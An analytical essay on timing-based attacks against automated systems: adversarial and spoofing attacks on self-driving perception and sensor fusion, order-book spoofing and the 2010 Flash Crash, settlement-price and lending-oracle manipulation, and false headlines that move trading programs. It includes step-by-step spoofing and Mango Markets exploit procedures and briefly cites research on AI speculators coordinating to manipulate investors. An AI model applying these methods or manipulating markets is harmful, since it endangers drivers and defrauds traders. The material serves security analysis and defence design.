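probability of hiding a sign = *p*ⁿ.

If an attack has a 50 percent chance of working on each of ten independent frames, it has a 99.9 percent chance of working at least once and a 0.1 percent chance of working on all ten. Successive frames are not independent, so actual results will be less extreme. Still, Wang and colleagues tried to hide signs in 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle, and 28 had no effect. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6 percent.

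False signs fool cars much more often. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that printed fakes fooled sign recognition in commercial vehicles on 97 percent of drives past them. The researchers cleared the cars' memory between runs so that a sign remembered from one run could not count as a success in the next. The fakes stayed in place throughout, so this was not a test of brief exposure. But in a car with this kind of memory, a sign that a billboard shows for half a second can have the same effect as one that stays in place.

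### Waiting until the car is unsure of its position

Combining several sensors usually makes a car harder to deceive. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) looked for the moments when it does not. They studied the positioning software of Apollo, the self-driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. The software combines satellite positioning (GPS), motion sensors, and lidar scans matched against a map. Apollo is more highly automated than a driver-assistance system, but other vehicles combine sensors by the same method.

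That method is the Kalman filter, which weights each new reading by how uncertain the current estimate is. In one dimension, let *x* be the estimated position and *P* its variance, and let *z* be a new reading with variance *R*. The updated estimate is

*x* + *K*(*z* − *x*), where *K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*).

The filter usually ignores a reading as an outlier if (*z* − *x*)² / (*P* + *R*) exceeds 3.84.

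Suppose GPS readings have a standard deviation of 30 centimeters. If the car's position estimate has a standard deviation of 10 centimeters, *K* is 0.1. The largest error that passes the outlier test is then 62 centimeters, and it shifts the estimate by 6 centimeters. If the estimate's standard deviation rises to 30 centimeters, *K* becomes 0.5, and an error of 83 centimeters passes the test and shifts the estimate by 42 centimeters. Uncertainty in the position estimate therefore helps the attacker, because the filter accepts larger errors and gives them more weight.

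In Apollo, five lidar readings arrive between one GPS reading and the next, and they normally correct the position estimate. Shen and colleagues searched a four-minute recorded drive for the largest error that ten seconds of false GPS readings could cause. In 76 percent of the ten-second windows, no attack they tried moved the estimate by the 0.9 meters needed to take a car off a local road. But in 14 percent, the error grew exponentially and passed two meters. By then the lidar readings differed so much from the corrupted estimate that the filter rejected them as outliers. These windows occurred when the estimate and the lidar readings were both unusually uncertain. In an artificial recording without sensor noise, the error stayed below 8 centimeters.

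An attacker cannot see the filter's uncertainty directly. Shen and colleagues designed an attack, FusionRipper, in which the attacker follows the car while sending false GPS signals and watches for drift that reveals a vulnerable period. The attacker rapidly increases the error only after seeing this drift. Given two minutes and the best settings for each of six recorded drives, the attack would have taken the car off the road in at least 97 percent of attempts and into the opposite lane in at least 91 percent. Successful attempts took less than 35 seconds on average. With settings worked out in advance, which is more realistic, the rates were 84 and 81 percent.

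A FusionRipper attacker may have to transmit for two minutes to catch a window of a few seconds, so the attack is only partly brief. The filter also calculates its own uncertainty at every step, which helps a defender. The car could slow down when the uncertainty rises, or compare its position with the lane markings its camera detects. In the systems that Shen and colleagues describe, the perception software checked only for obstacles, so nothing else would have detected that the car was leaving its lane.

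Sensor fusion also depends on readings taken at the same moment. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) delayed sensor data without altering its content. Delaying lidar by a single frame reduced the accuracy of some object detectors by up to 88.5 percent, and delaying the camera by three frames reduced tracking accuracy by 73 percent.

### Choosing when to alter a command

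Zhou and colleagues bypassed the sensors and altered the commands that go to the accelerator, brakes and steering. They tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system made by Comma.ai, in the driving simulator CARLA. In each 50-second run, the car approached a slower one at 60 miles per hour.

Their attacker uses a few hand-written rules to identify situations where a particular command would be dangerous, whereas some of the game-playing attacks simulate the future to find the best moment. One rule makes the car accelerate when it is too close to the one ahead and still gaining on it. A hazard occurs when the car gets dangerously close to the one ahead, leaves its lane, or stops for no reason.

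The simulated driver notices anything abnormal within a hundredth of a second, begins to react 2.5 seconds later, and needs roughly another 1.5 seconds to brake fully, for a total response time of about four seconds. Attacks that steered the car to the right caused a hazard after 1.4 seconds on average, before the driver had begun to react. Acceleration attacks took about five seconds to cause one, which would have left time to brake if the driver had noticed the attack when it began.

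In the sample of acceleration attacks that Zhou and colleagues plotted, an attack succeeded only if it lasted at least 1.5 seconds and began no earlier than about second 24 of the run, when the critical window opened. None of the attacks lasted longer than about 2.5 seconds, so a much longer one might succeed by starting earlier and continuing into the window.

The table compares attack strategies. The attacker injected fixed commands in the first four, and chose smaller ones in the last to avoid triggering safety checks or drawing the driver's attention.

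| Start | Duration | Commands | Runs with a hazard | Runs with an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random, 0.5 to 2.5 seconds | Fixed | 39.8% | 22.9% |
| Random | 2.5 seconds | Fixed | 53.5% | 35.8% |
| Chosen | Random, 0.5 to 2.5 seconds | Fixed | 26.9% | 23.1% |
| Chosen | Chosen | Fixed | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| Chosen | Chosen | Adjusted | 83.4% | 44.5% |

The headline figure of 83.4 percent reflects changes in both timing and commands. The rise from 53.5 to 76.6 percent is the best estimate of timing's contribution, because both figures come from fixed commands. In both cases the attack probably lasted about 2.5 seconds, since the driver noticed the chosen attacks at once and the attacker stopped when the driver took over.

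Attacks in which only the start time was chosen did worse than random attacks. Zhou and colleagues do not explain this result. One possible explanation is that their rules start an attack as soon as a situation becomes dangerous, when a short attack may not be enough. A random attack sometimes starts later, with less distance left to cover.

Adjusting the commands made the attack harder to notice but weaker. The share of runs with a warning fell from 9.9 to 0.3 percent, and the driver prevented only one hazard. Hazards became more common, but accidents became less common. When the attacker used fixed commands, the driver prevented the original hazard in most of the acceleration attacks but often caused a new one, for example by stopping in the middle of a lane.

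These simulations left out encryption, intrusion detection, automatic emergency braking (which applies the brakes when a collision seems imminent), and the checks that Comma.ai's hardware makes on each command before passing it to the car. The adjusted commands stayed within the limits of those checks, but some of the fixed ones might not have. On the other hand, few real drivers would notice a fault within a hundredth of a second. The rates are therefore useful for comparing strategies but not for predicting how often an attack on a real car would succeed.

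### Adding the emergency brake

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) restored some of the missing protections in a follow-up study, *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*. They attacked OpenPilot's cruise control by altering its camera images. Small changes to the image of the car ahead made the car seem farther away, so OpenPilot sped up.

They first ran each attack 1,000 times without any safety measures. With well-chosen timing, the altered images caused a collision in every run. The same alterations succeeded in 3.5 percent of runs when they started at a random time and lasted for a random duration of up to 2.5 seconds. That difference is much larger than in the 2022 experiments, but it again combines the effects of start time and duration. Good timing was not sufficient by itself, since random changes to the image at well-chosen moments caused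 a collision in only 0.7 percent of runs.

The researchers then added a simulated driver, command checks and emergency braking. The result depended mainly on which camera the emergency brake used:

| Attack | Emergency braking | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images | Off, or using the attacked camera | 82.6% |
| Altered images | Using a separate camera | 48.7% |
| Altered commands | Off | 81.9% |
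| Altered commands | On | 20.3% |

The last two rows use a method based on the 2022 attack, so they give some idea of what its simulations missed. Emergency braking stopped about three-quarters of the acceleration attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It would probably do much less against the steering attacks, which were the fastest. Altered images worked better because they changed the car's speed gradually, and the brake came on too late in almost half the runs even when its own camera was untouched.

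The attack's success also depended on the simulated driver, who intervened when the altered pixels on the display exceeded a threshold. At most thresholds the attack succeeded 82.6 percent of the time, but at the most sensitive settings the rate fell to 20.4 percent and then to zero. In a survey of 30 people, participants could hardly see the changes, so the less sensitive settings are probably more realistic.

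Zhou and colleagues also tried the attack on a real 2020 Lexus running OpenPilot. With its cruise speed set to 28 miles per hour, the Lexus approached a dummy car made of plastic pipe, with a photograph of a car's rear on the back. The Lexus followed at a safe distance without the attack but hit the dummy under attack, even though emergency braking had activated. The collision warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before impact, too late for an average driver to react and avoid the crash. Forward collision warnings can often come several seconds ahead, according to *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025).

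This is the best evidence that such attacks work outside a simulator, but it assumes a powerful attacker, since the researchers had installed malicious software that altered the images inside the car. They also could not test closed systems such as Tesla's.

### Tests of newer driving models

In some recent attacks, the timing depends on the car's position. *PHANTOM* (2025) uses distorted artwork that stays in place all day, needs no trigger, and resembles a real object only from a particular viewpoint. Object detectors began to misread it when a car traveling at 30 to 40 miles per hour was about eight meters away. That left 0.4 to 0.6 seconds to react, when a safe maneuver needs at least 1.5.

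Most tests of newer models interfere on a fixed schedule instead:

- *ATLAS* (2026), a set of test data for lidar systems, alternates 3.2 seconds of false readings with 3.2 seconds of clean ones.
- *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) projects false lane markings for eight seconds, always starting at second 5.
- *AD²* (2026) attacks two neural networks that drive directly from sensor data, and varies the interval between attacked frames and, for one of its two attacks, the size of the perturbation.

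These tests show whether a system can withstand interference of a given length, but a system that passes could still fail if the same interference came as the car entered a junction.

*Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) tests an attack on models that describe driving videos in words. The attack selects and perturbs the frames that best match a caption of the scene. The full version, which also disrupts the motion between frames, succeeded in 71 to 84 percent of cases against two general-purpose models on one set of videos. Success meant that the model's description changed, and the models did not control a vehicle. The frames that best match a caption may also not be the ones in which a driving error would do the most harm.

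The definition of a successful attack can also exclude brief errors. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which tests driving models that reason in words before they act, counts a change of path only if the car is at least half a meter off course for three steps in a row. This filters out noise, and a deviation of that size for one step is usually harmless, but it may be dangerous beside a truck in a narrow lane.

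### The cost of waiting for confirmation

Waiting longer before reacting is the obvious defense against a half-second phantom, but it would also delay the reaction to a real pedestrian who has just come into the camera's view.

A car traveling at 60 miles per hour that can slow by 7 meters per second every second needs 51 meters to stop. If an obstacle appears 51 meters ahead, a car that brakes at once just avoids it. The table shows what happens if the software waits for confirmation before braking.

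| Wait | Distance covered while waiting | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 2.7 meters | 14 mph |
| 0.2 seconds | 5.4 meters | 19 mph |
| 0.5 seconds | 13.4 meters | 31 mph |

Waiting half a second would defeat the shortest phantoms that reliably fooled the Tesla, but in this example it would also cause a collision at 31 miles per hour. The wait would add little protection, because an attacker who controls a billboard can show the sign for 0.7 seconds instead. People would have more chance to notice the longer display, but this would hinder the attacker only slightly.

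Delay can also make driving unstable. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) added delays to the output of neural networks that drive a car. With up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, the car completed at least 91 percent of routes. With 200 milliseconds, it completed at most 8 percent and collided in at least 83 percent. A confirmation rule would do less harm than these results suggest, because it would delay only the response to new objects, not every steering correction.

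Waiting also fails against a deception that looks consistent over time. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed pattern on a vehicle that looks different as the viewing angle changes. In one case, the vehicle seemed to drift 0.31, then 0.63, then 0.91 meters toward the approaching car's path, and the car braked hard. Each frame supported the one before it, so more frames would have strengthened the error.

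Confirmation works better when the attacker cannot predict what each frame requires. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) considers an attacker who has broken into a car's internal network and inserts false images. The proposed defense varies the width of the camera's frames in a secret sequence, so a false frame with the wrong width can be detected. If the attacker guesses the width correctly one time in four, and the software must see a sign in six consecutive frames before it reacts, the attack succeeds about once in 4,000 attempts. The defense does not make the car wait longer before reacting. It does not stop an attacker who displays a false sign on a billboard, because the camera itself records that sign.

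A car can check some detections for longer than others. It can usually see a stop sign from far enough away to spend half a second checking it and comparing it with a map. For an obstacle close ahead, it could brake gently at once and brake fully only when later frames or another sensor confirm the obstacle. Gentle braking for a phantom is much less likely to cause a rear-end collision than an emergency stop. The car would still be vulnerable when an obstacle appears so close that only full braking would avoid it. An attacker who knows the rule can project a pedestrian at that distance, where the software has no time to check.

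## Electronic markets: the 2010 Flash Crash, spoofing and settlement prices

Like a car's braking software, a trading program can react at once or wait for confirmation. Waiting costs money because a faster program gets the good price first. Trading programs react in large part to other traders' orders, which anyone with an account can post and withdraw within a fraction of a second.

Most of the automated systems in the best-known market cases followed simple, fixed rules, such as selling a set share of recent trading volume or lending against the latest price, and did not learn from experience. Programs that use language models to trade on the news came later.

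### What an order book contains

An electronic exchange keeps a list of all the orders waiting to trade, called the order book. It has bids to buy on one side and offers to sell on the other, and a trade happens when someone accepts a waiting order. The quantity waiting near the current price is the market's depth. A large sale moves the price much less in a deep market than in a thin one.

The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) describes how its order book works. Orders at better prices trade first, and orders at the same price trade in the order they arrived. The exchange shows everyone the quantities waiting at up to ten price levels on each side of the last trade, but not who placed the orders, so traders can't tell from the display whether ten orders came from one trader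 or from ten.

A trading program can reduce the book to a single number. If *B* is the quantity waiting to buy and *S* the quantity waiting to sell, the imbalance is

*I* = (*B* − *S*) / (*B* + *S*).

It runs from −1, when there are only sellers, to 1, when there are only buyers. A strongly negative value suggests that the price is about to fall. Market makers, who offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the small difference between the two prices, can use this signal to withdraw their bids before the price moves against them.

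Speed matters in electronic markets. Kirilenko and colleagues studied the 16 most active accounts among those that bought and sold all day while holding little, and called them High Frequency Traders. These fast traders made 34 percent of all purchases that accepted the best waiting offer, but 58 percent of purchases in the last 100 contracts bought before that offer price rose. The researchers could not tell whether the traders were reacting to changes in the order book or to other information.

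### Spoofing step by step

Suppose a spoofer wants to buy 100 shares slightly below the going price. The table shows an invented order book before and after the spoofer's orders arrive.

| Price | Before | With the spoofer's orders |
|---|---|---|
| $100.03 | 300 to sell | 1,900 to sell (1,600 false) |
| $100.02 | 200 to sell | 1,000 to sell (800 false) |
| $100.01 | 100 to sell | 100 to sell |
| $100.00 | 100 to buy | 100 to buy |
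| $99.99 | 200 to buy | 200 to buy |
| $99.98 | None | 100 to buy (genuine) |
| $99.97 | 300 to buy | 300 to buy |

1. The spoofer places a genuine order to buy 100 shares at $99.98, then false orders to sell 2,400 shares at higher prices.
2. The imbalance goes from 0 to −0.62. Other programs expect a fall and cancel their bids at $100.00 and $99.99.
3. Another program hurries to sell 100 shares. The best remaining bid is the spoofer's, at $99.98.
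4. The spoofer cancels the false orders. The imbalance disappears and other traders restore their bids.
5. The spoofer sells the 100 shares at $100.00 and makes $2.

Two dollars is not much, but a program can repeat the cycle all day with far larger orders. The false orders need to last only until other programs react. They are priced a cent or two above the best offer, so a buyer would have to take the genuine offers first, and the spoofer can usually cancel in time.

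Spoofing resembles a check-to-use race. The false offers were open to anyone when other programs read the order book, but were gone soon after those programs acted on them. A program could give less weight to new orders, but this has the same drawbacks as making a car wait before it brakes. An exchange could require every order to stay in the book for a minimum time, which would expose spoofers to unwanted trades. Honest market makers would face the same risk, and would probably offer less depth or charge more for it.

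### May 6, 2010

In the Flash Crash, US share and futures prices fell and recovered in little more than half an hour. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a reconstruction in autumn 2010. The timeline below, in Eastern time, draws on the long extracts from it that Kirilenko and colleagues reprint and on the summary in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

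| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:30 | The Dow Jones Industrial Average is down about 2.5 percent on worries about European debt. E-mini bids have shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion. |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts an automated sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for its shares. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Fast traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. The E-mini falls about 3 percent. |
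| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7 percent. |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of bids remain, under 1 percent of the morning's depth. The exchange pauses E-mini trading. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises. |
| 2:51 | The fund's program finishes selling. |
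| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the drop. |

The fund's program was set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and it finished in about 20 minutes. A sale of similar size by the same firm within the previous year had taken five hours and combined manual trading with an algorithm.

The program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more contracts. But fast traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without adding any lasting buyers. To see how this can feed on itself, let *q*(*t*) be the number of contracts the program sells in minute *t*, *W* the trading that would have happened anyway, and *m* the number of times each of the program's contracts changes hands. Then

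*q*(*t* + 1) = 0.09 × (*W* + *m* × *q*(*t*)).

If *W* is 10,000 contracts a minute and each contract changes hands once, the program's sales level off at about 990 contracts a minute. If each changes hands five times, they level off at about 1,640, and at nine times, about 4,740. Above eleven times, they keep growing. The values of *W* and *m* are invented, but the program did follow the 9 percent rule.

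The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's Stop Logic safeguard triggered the pause. Many traders leave stop orders, which become sell orders once the price falls to a chosen level, so one fall can set off another. Stop Logic halts trading when a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini's price more than six index points, roughly half a percent. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then held an auction to set the reopening price.

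CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause led to the recovery by letting traders supply the missing orders. CME has an interest in saying so, and nobody knows what would have happened without the pause, but the fund's sales give the claim some support. The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, while the price collapsed, and the other 40,000 in less than six minutes afterwards, while the price rose. The size of the sale therefore cannot explain the final plunge by itself. The immediate problem was a lack of bids during a few seconds, and the five-second pause was long enough for some to return.

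The disruption in individual shares developed more slowly. Many firms' systems shut down automatically when prices moved too far, and staff had to check whether the prices were real or a data error. Each shutdown made sense for the firm, but together they removed most of the buyers in some shares. Some sell orders then executed at a penny, against bids that market makers had posted only because they had to quote a price at all times. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60 percent above or below the security's 2:40 price. The exchanges later cancelled those trades but let many less extreme ones stand.

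### How much Navinder Sarao contributed

The staff report did not attribute the crash to a manipulator. Five years later, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a British futures trader. According to the indictment (US Department of Justice, 2015), Sarao had been placing large E-mini sell orders at several prices at once since about January 2009 to create a false appearance of supply. This form of spoofing is known as layering. He allegedly used a custom program that nearly eliminated the risk of the orders being filled. The indictment describes layering as a cycle that lasts seconds and that a trader repeats through the day, so a persistent scheme consists of many brief deceptions.

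Fortune (2016) reports that on the day of the crash, Sarao placed about $200 million of sell orders, more than a fifth of all orders in the period. The program modified them thousands of times before he cancelled them. Sarao signed the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* in November 2016. MLex's *Flash crash trader pleads guilty, agrees to $38 million fine* (2016) reports that he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and that a parallel CFTC case covered at least 12 days between April 2010 and March 2014. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, after prosecutors praised his help in identifying other cheats. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that the false orders "may have contributed" to the crash.

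Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing, but his plea does not establish how much the spoofing moved the market that afternoon. The argument for a large effect is based on the size of his false orders, which were worth $200 million, equal to about 8 percent of all the E-mini bids left in the early afternoon. Programs that tracked the imbalance between buy and sell orders would have had reason to withdraw their own bids.

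Two facts count against the claim that Sarao's false orders caused the crash. He used the same method on many other days without causing a crash, so the orders were not enough by themselves. Also, according to the government's own complaint, the layering program stopped at about 2:40, roughly five minutes before the bids ran out. Some buyers may have been slow to return, so the program could still have had an effect, but its false sell orders were no longer in the book during the steepest fall.

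Kirilenko and colleagues show how the market could have crashed without Sarao. Traders who were reducing their holdings for the day sold about 30,000 more contracts than traders who were increasing theirs bought. The fast traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never more than 1,500. Most of the excess went to other traders, many of whom probably bought E-minis while selling shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. The slower market makers changed how they traded as prices fell. The fast traders did not detectably change, though their sale of about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause coincided with a further drop.

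This study cannot settle the argument about Sarao because its data include only completed trades, not cancelled orders. Measuring his effect would require the full record of orders and a way to rerun the afternoon without the false ones. Researchers can do that with a saved video game but not with a market. On the evidence available, Sarao probably made a fragile market somewhat worse, while the fund's sale, the thin order book and the reactions of other traders caused most of the crash. In *Crash Cart*, Bart Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, had already concluded that "there was no one culprit".

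A manipulator who understood these reactions could exploit them. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presents research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. If these investors' trades extend every price move by half, a 1 percent push becomes 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 percent, and the manipulator pays only for the first 1 percent. The push can be brief because the price keeps moving after it ends. This research concerns possible manipulation by AI speculators, whereas the fund's program in 2010 amplified the fall unintentionally.

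### Circuit breakers and their delays

In June 2010 the SEC and the exchanges introduced a circuit breaker for single stocks. If a price moved 10 percent within five minutes, trading in that stock stopped for five minutes. The halt began only after the trade that broke the limit had gone through, so one mistaken order could halt a stock.

Limit Up-Limit Down, which replaced this rule from 2013, blocks the trade instead. It works in three stages:

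1. The system calculates a reference price, the average price of trades over the previous five minutes.
2. It sets a band around that price, and no trade may take place outside it. For most large companies' shares, the band is 5 percent either way during most of the day.
3. If sellers are offering shares at the lower limit and those offers do not clear within 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The same applies to bids at the upper limit.

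The 15-second wait allows prices to recover from brief errors without a halt, but it also gives a fast attack time to finish. Suppose a stock at $100 drops to $95 in two seconds, stays there for ten and then recovers. Trading does not pause, yet every stop order between $95 and $100 may have turned into a sale. The time to hazard is two seconds at most, but the pause cannot begin until 15 seconds after the price reaches the limit.

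A slower fall can also stay within the price limits, because the reference price falls too. If a stock falls steadily from $100 to $95 in four and a half minutes, about as far and as fast as the E-mini fell, the five-minute average drops to about $98 by the end. The lower limit is then about $93, so the price never reaches it.

In both examples, the band still limits how bad a single trade can be. It would have prevented a sale at a penny. A steering limit protects a car in the same way.

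Stop Logic reacted immediately, and to a much smaller move. A stock exchange could copy it, but ordinary news would then trigger more halts, and each halt stops people who need to trade. A manipulator might even trigger one to trap a rival in a losing position. The whole stock market also has circuit breakers, which now take effect when the S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 percent below the previous day's close. The earlier versions did not trigger on May 6, even though the Dow lost nearly 1,000 points.

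### A settlement price on a known day

Some contracts have a critical window that is known in advance. An index option's payout depends on the level of a share index on a fixed expiry day. In India, that level comes from the average prices of the index's shares in the last half hour of trading.

Suppose a trader holds options that gain 1 million rupees for every point lower the index closes. Selling enough shares to lower the close by ten points loses the trader 4 million rupees, but the options gain 10 million, for a net profit of 6 million. If the trader doubles the options position, the gain doubles but the cost of moving the index stays the same. The scheme is therefore most profitable where the options market is large compared with the market in the underlying shares.

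In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused Jane Street, a US trading firm, of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. Finnovate's *Jane Street vs SEBI* summarizes the accusation as influencing the index through large trades on expiry days. SEBI's order alleges that on most of the days in question, the firm bought bank shares and futures in the morning, used options to make a much larger bet that the index would fall, and sold the shares later in the day. On a few days, it allegedly traded heavily toward the close to shift the settlement level. Only this second pattern targets the moment of settlement, and it lasted far longer than a spoofing cycle.

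SEBI barred Jane Street from trading and impounded 48 billion rupees (FOW, 2025). It also told the firm to close its open positions within three months or by their expiry, whichever came first (Fortune, 2025).

Jane Street disputes the findings and told its staff that the trades were ordinary index arbitrage, in which a trader buys in the cheaper of two markets and sells in the more expensive one. The direction of the trades alone is weak evidence against this defense, because an arbitrageur and a manipulator can both buy shares while betting against the index through options. Relative size is better evidence, because the two sides of an arbitrage should roughly match, and SEBI's case relies on an options side several times larger than the other. The firm also argues that earlier reviews by the stock exchange and a SEBI department found no manipulation, according to Outlook Business' *Market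 Probe Escalates*, and that SEBI withheld records the firm needs for its defense.

The case has so far centered on those records. *SAT gives Sebi 3 weeks to reply to Jane Street plea* (Staney, 2025) reports that India's Securities Appellate Tribunal admitted the firm's appeal in September 2025 and gave SEBI three weeks to explain why it had not shared the documents. SEBI's lawyer replied that the regulator had already supplied 10 gigabytes of data and that the investigation might widen. *Jane Street vs Sebi* (Business Today, 2026) reports that the tribunal adjourned the hearing in February 2026. The tribunal had not ruled by then on whether Jane Street manipulated the index.

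### Borrowing against a brief price

Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform that ran on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Its software let customers borrow against the current market value of their holdings, which it took from an automated price feed. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg used this rule to withdraw about $110 million:

1. Eisenberg traded with himself, using two accounts, to build a large position that would gain if MNGO, the platform's own token, rose in price.
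2. Eisenberg bought MNGO on the exchanges that supplied the price feed. Few people traded the token, and the price rose about thirteenfold within half an hour.
3. The software counted the gain as collateral and let Eisenberg borrow other customers' cryptocurrency against it.
4. Eisenberg withdrew the borrowed funds. The token's price collapsed, and the collateral no longer covered the loans.

The inflated price had to last only until the withdrawals went through. The software checked the collateral before each loan but had no way to recover the money when the price fell a few minutes later.

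Eisenberg called this a legal trading strategy, but a jury convicted him in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On May 23, 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the two commodities convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that prosecutors had not sufficiently linked the trading to New York, where they brought the case, and had not proved a false statement, which the wire fraud charge required. According to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025), the Justice Department could still prosecute the two commodities charges again.

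The wire fraud ruling depends on whether anyone was deceived. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes the judge as writing that the platform "automatically measured the actual value of his collateral", so Eisenberg had made no false representation. The platform had no terms of service, and the judge saw no evidence that its "borrow" function carried a duty to repay. Prosecutors appealed in December 2025. They argue that the word "borrow" implies repayment, and that the user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid the loan.

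The judge's description of the software is accurate, whatever the appeal court decides. The price feed reported actual trading prices. The weakness was in the lending rule, which used a price that held for a few minutes to estimate what the collateral would sell for later.

### What averaging can and cannot do

The usual remedy is to replace the latest price with an average over time. A time-weighted average gives every interval the same weight. If the normal price is *p* and an attacker holds it at *p′* for *k* of the *n* intervals, the average moves by

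(*k*/*n*) × (*p′* − *p*).

To raise the average by a fraction *s*, the attacker therefore has to raise the price by a fraction *ns*/*k*. With 30 one-minute intervals, raising the average by 5 percent takes a 150 percent price rise for one minute. Lowering the average is harder because the price cannot go below zero, and even a price of zero for one minute lowers the 30-minute average by only 3.3 percent.

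Averaging gives the attacker a reason to take longer, though it does not rule out the attack. Suppose other traders push the price back every minute, and the attacker's loss in each minute grows with the square of the price change, since a bigger change means buying more at worse prices. Raising the price 5 percent for all 30 minutes then costs one-thirtieth as much as raising it 150 percent for one minute, and produces the same average. A sensible attacker would choose the longer push, which gives other traders more time to sell at the inflated price and the platform more time to notice.

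The averaging period also has to be long compared with the attack. If someone holds a token at thirteen times its normal price for ten minutes, a 30-minute average rises to five times normal, while a 24-hour average rises by only about 8 percent.

But a longer average is slower to reflect real price changes, and an attacker can exploit that too. Suppose a platform lends up to 80 percent of a token's average price, and bad news cuts the market price from $100 to $60. After one minute, the 30-minute average is still $98.67, so the platform lends almost $79 against a token that costs $60. A borrower can buy the token, take the loan, abandon the token and keep the difference, without manipulating any price. This remains profitable until the average falls to $75, which takes about 19 minutes.

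| Length of average | Rise needed for one minute to lift the average by 5% | Time the platform lends too much after a sudden 40% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5% | Less than 1 minute |
| 10 minutes | 50% | About 6 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 150% | About 19 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 300% | About 38 minutes |

Both columns grow in proportion to the length of the average, so no length solves both problems. Other kinds of average change the attacker's task. The median of 30 one-minute prices hardly moves until the attacker controls about half of them, but it is also slow to follow a real fall. Indian closing prices use an average weighted by trading volume, so heavy traders have more influence on it. A trader who accounts for 20 percent of the volume, at prices 1 percent below everyone else's, lowers the average by 0.2 percent.

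A lender can avoid part of the dilemma by valuing collateral for new loans at the lower of the average and the current price. The average then protects it against a brief rise, and the current price protects it against a real fall. If the lender used the same rule to decide when to sell collateral, an attacker could force sales by pushing the price down for a moment. The average is safer for that decision, although in a real crash the lender would start selling late.

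## Trading agents that act on a false headline

Spoofers and price manipulators have to put orders or money into the market, but someone who spreads a false report can let its readers do the trading. Those readers need to believe the report only until a correction arrives.

### Markets misled for minutes

| False report | Price move | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| August 25, 2000: a fake press release says that the chief executive of Emulex, a maker of computer networking equipment, has resigned and that the company will restate its earnings. | The shares fall from about $104 to $43 in 16 minutes. | Nasdaq stops trading in the shares and the company denies the report. The price recovers most of its loss that afternoon. |
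| April 23, 2013: hackers use the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account to report explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. | The S&P 500 falls about 1 percent within three minutes. | AP and the White House deny the report, and the index recovers within minutes. |
| April 7, 2025: posts on X say that the White House is considering a 90-day pause in tariffs for every country except China. | The S&P 500, down more than 4 percent earlier that morning, is up more than 3 percent about ten minutes after the report. | The White House calls the report fake within about half an hour, and the index loses the gain. |

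*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) puts Emulex's loss of market value at $2.2 billion. The person who wrote the release had sold borrowed shares beforehand and profited from the fall. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites an estimated loss of $136 billion in market value across the S&P 500 after the AP hoax.

It is unclear how much of this trading was automatic. Programs that traded on news were rare in 2000, and the Emulex release spread largely because news services repeated it. The AP hoax is the usual example of machines trading on a headline, and the first of these two studies, from September 2026, attributes the fall to automated systems. Wang and Saxena say in the second, from October, that they know of no published estimate of how many automated readers took part. The main evidence is the speed of the fall, but programs that follow only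 prices and order books could have added to it once a few people sold. The 2025 tariff report reached programs and television viewers at about the same time, so their reactions cannot be separated in the price record.

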